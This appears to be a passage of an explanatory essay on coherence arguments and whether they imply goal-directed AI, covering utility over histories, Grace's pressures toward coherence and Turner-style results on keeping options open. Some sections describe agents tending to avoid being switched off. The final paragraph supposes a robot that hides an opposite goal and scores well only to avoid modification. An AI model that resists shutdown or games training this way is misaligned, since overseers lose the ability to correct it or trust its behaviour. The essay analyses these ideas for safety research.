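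*Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* illustrates what coherence requires when resources are limited. Robert runs a hospital with $100 million to spend and wants to save as many lives as possible. A liver transplant costs $1 million and saves one life, while a dialysis machine costs $100,000 and saves three. If he pays for the transplant but not the machine, he could buy the machine instead, saving two more lives and spending $900,000 less. If he does save as many lives as possible, his choices must fit a single price per life, apart from complications when an option exceeds his remaining budget.

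Suppose Robert has a budget every year forever. If he saves at least one life each year, the undiscounted total is infinite whatever else he does. Failing to buy the dialysis machine in one year doesn't change the long-run average either. That mistake does make his plan worse if he discounts future lives or compares plans by overtaking.

The circular taxi trip raises the same issue. The table shows whether an agent could take the trip and still maximise its utility, assuming it could have stayed in Berkeley for free. The last three rows also assume the agent wants more money and gets nothing else from the trip.

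| What utility depends on | One circular trip | A circular trip every day |
|---|---|---|
| Anything in the history | Possible | Possible |
| Money on a fixed final date | Ruled out | Ruled out |
| Discounted income after fares | Ruled out | Ruled out |
| Long-run average income after fares | Possible | Ruled out |

These differences matter if we want to predict that an agent with goals about outcomes will avoid waste, even though modelling the universe as finite or infinite shouldn't greatly affect what we expect AI systems to do over the next few centuries. An agent that maximises discounted income won't take the circular trip today, but one that maximises long-run average income could ride in circles for centuries and still achieve the best possible average, provided that it eventually stops and can recover. We can ignore the differences if we only want to show that utility over histories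 excludes no behaviour, since the repaired constructions work on an endless horizon.

### Treating similar histories as one outcome

The coherence argument can also rule out some behaviour if we group histories into outcomes. We could treat two histories as the same outcome if no person, training process or other source of optimisation is likely to favour one over the other. Two random sequences of twitches would then usually be the same outcome, so no utility function on outcomes could favour the exact sequence the robot produced.

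The robot's behaviour would still maximise a utility function that gives every outcome the same value, so we would also have to exclude widespread indifference and say which outcomes are better. Suppose the robot's twitching drains a battery that it could have used to deliver parcels. This is wasteful if its goal is to deliver parcels, but optimal if its goal is to deliver none.

These additions can make the claim useful. If we know that a company wants more deliveries and will modify any robot that wastes its battery, we can predict that its robots will waste less. But this prediction relies on facts about what the company wants and what it can change, which coherence theorems don't supply.

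### Pressure on an agent's preferences

Shah's construction shows that any policy could belong to a coherent agent, but it doesn't show that every agent is coherent. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* (2019) calls his argument technically sound, but says that it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. Grace suggests one based on what goes on inside an agent. For example, a twitching creature may have preferences that have nothing to do with twitching. If it can notice that its behaviour conflicts with them, it has a reason to change, even though some other utility function would fit its behaviour perfectly.

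In Grace's main example, an assistant program offers to buy its owner a gym membership for $5 a week. It then upgrades to a $7 membership with morning classes, and later saves $1 by accepting a deal that allows only evening visits. The owner ends up paying $6 for a membership without the morning classes that justified the upgrade. If the program wants a good membership and a low price but weighs them inconsistently from one choice to the next, it is wasting money, so it and the people who build or use it have a reason to make its preferences more consistent. An outside observer could instead suppose that the program wanted this exact series of deals.

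Grace illustrates the difference between behaviour and preferences with two parked cars. In one, a couple are happy to sit and talk, while in the other, a couple can't agree whether to go to the mountains or the sea. Both cars are standing still, but the second will probably drive off once the couple settle their disagreement. Similarly, two agents may behave identically for now but be under different pressures to change.

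Grace guesses that such pressures tend to make agents more goal-directed. An agent that sometimes works towards a result and sometimes against it wastes effort, so removing the conflict makes it more effective. An agent that trades red balls for anything from ten to fifteen blue balls, without a consistent rule, will more likely settle on a rate of about twelve than acquire a desire for one exact sequence of trades. But if it consistently values red balls at fifteen blue ones on Tuesdays and ten on other days, coherence gives it no reason to change. (Its owner may still object when it pays $15 for a ball on a Tuesday.)

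How strong these pressures are is an open question. Grace cites humans as evidence that they can be weak, since hundreds of thousands of years haven't made us coherent, though she adds that designers can sometimes do quickly what took evolution much longer. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* concludes that there is some pressure towards coherence, and arguably towards goals, if a system is at least slightly goal-directed to begin with, but not that advanced systems must become coherent.

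### How many utility functions favour keeping options open?

Even if every behaviour is optimal for some utility function, some behaviours may be optimal for many more utility functions than others. Suppose an agent can either switch itself off permanently or stay on and move to one of nine rooms, where it will remain. If we draw a utility for each of the ten outcomes independently from the same continuous distribution, being off is the best outcome with probability 1/10. Staying on is best for the other 90 per cent of utility functions because it allows nine of the ten outcomes.

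Alexander Turner and colleagues proved general theorems of this kind, in which most utility functions favour actions that keep more outcomes within reach. These results help explain why agents with very different goals might all avoid being switched off. The example also works on an endless horizon if each of the ten states has its own randomly chosen reward and the agent maximises its long-run average reward, because its best plan is still to settle in the state with the highest reward.

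The result changes if utility can depend on the agent's actions as well as its observations. As in the first section, suppose that after the agent switches off, it observes "stopped" at every step. In the formal model it still chooses actions, although they have no effect. If there are two possible actions at each of three steps and the environment is deterministic, there are eight possible histories, four that begin with switching off and four with staying on. If we draw their utilities independently from the same continuous distribution, each first action is equally likely to be best.

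With infinitely many steps, we can't compare the two actions by counting histories, and drawing an independent utility for each history generally doesn't give a measurable function. But the symmetry remains, because swapping the utilities of each pair of histories that differ in their first action and have the same later actions turns any utility function that favours switching off into one that favours staying on, and vice versa. So the tendency to stay on disappears if all such functions are equally likely. It returns if utility depends only on observations, because the actions of an agent that is off no longer create distinct outcomes.

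These counts are evidence about an actual AI system only if its goals resemble a random draw from the chosen set. Developers don't choose goals at random, and they might train a system to value being switched off on request, no matter how many utility functions favour staying on.

### Simple goals

We could also assume that an advanced agent's utility function is simple. Shah expects an agent with an explicitly represented utility function to usually be goal-directed, because such a function would have to be relatively simple. A simple function is more likely to express a goal like "deliver as many parcels as possible" than to list the correct twitch after each of a billion histories.

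But a simple utility function doesn't always describe what we would normally call a goal. The rule "always choose the action whose name starts with A" is short, and so is a utility function that rewards following it. Measuring simplicity by the length of the shortest description doesn't clearly separate goals from rules either. The policy "search for the plan that delivers the most parcels and follow it" is only slightly longer than the goal of delivering the most parcels, and Shah's construction turns a short policy into a short utility function.

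Goals and rules are easier to tell apart when circumstances change. If a delivery robot's usual road is blocked, we would expect it to look for another route if its goal is to deliver parcels, but to keep trying the blocked road if it follows the rule "turn left at the bank". A goal is therefore a useful explanation if it lets us predict behaviour in situations that we didn't use to choose the explanation. Shah's constructed utility function doesn't let us do this unless we already know what the policy does in those situations.

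### Training that rewards results

Defenders of the coherence argument can reply that training will determine which preferences an agent has. If a training process scores an agent by later results, it will give low scores to strategies that waste time or money going in circles, even though some utility function on histories would fit them. Critics answer that most of the conclusion then depends on a prediction about how developers will train AI systems. Coherence helps us predict what an agent will do if it cares mainly about results, but the VNM theorem gives us no reason to think that it will care mainly about results.

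The prediction is at least reasonable. Developers already train AI systems on tasks where a program can check the result, such as writing code that passes a set of tests. A system that always chose the action whose name starts with A would score badly on most of these tasks. Training therefore excludes many policies that the axioms allow.

Training need not produce a system that cares only about results, because a developer can also reward it for asking permission, staying within a budget or stopping when told to. These behaviours concern what happens during a history as well as how it ends. A system that learns to value them could be coherent without pursuing its other goals by every available means.

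Developers also can't tell from training which endless goal an agent has. Suppose they score a delivery robot at the end of each day. They can give higher scores to robots that deliver more parcels, but they can't directly reward lighting a lamp infinitely often, because no finite history shows whether a robot has met this goal. If a robot with the lamp goal expects its developers to modify it after a low score, it has a reason to deliver parcels efficiently. A robot that wants the lamp to stay dark from some point on has the same reason if it expects the same response. Both robots could get perfect scores, even though they have opposite goals.
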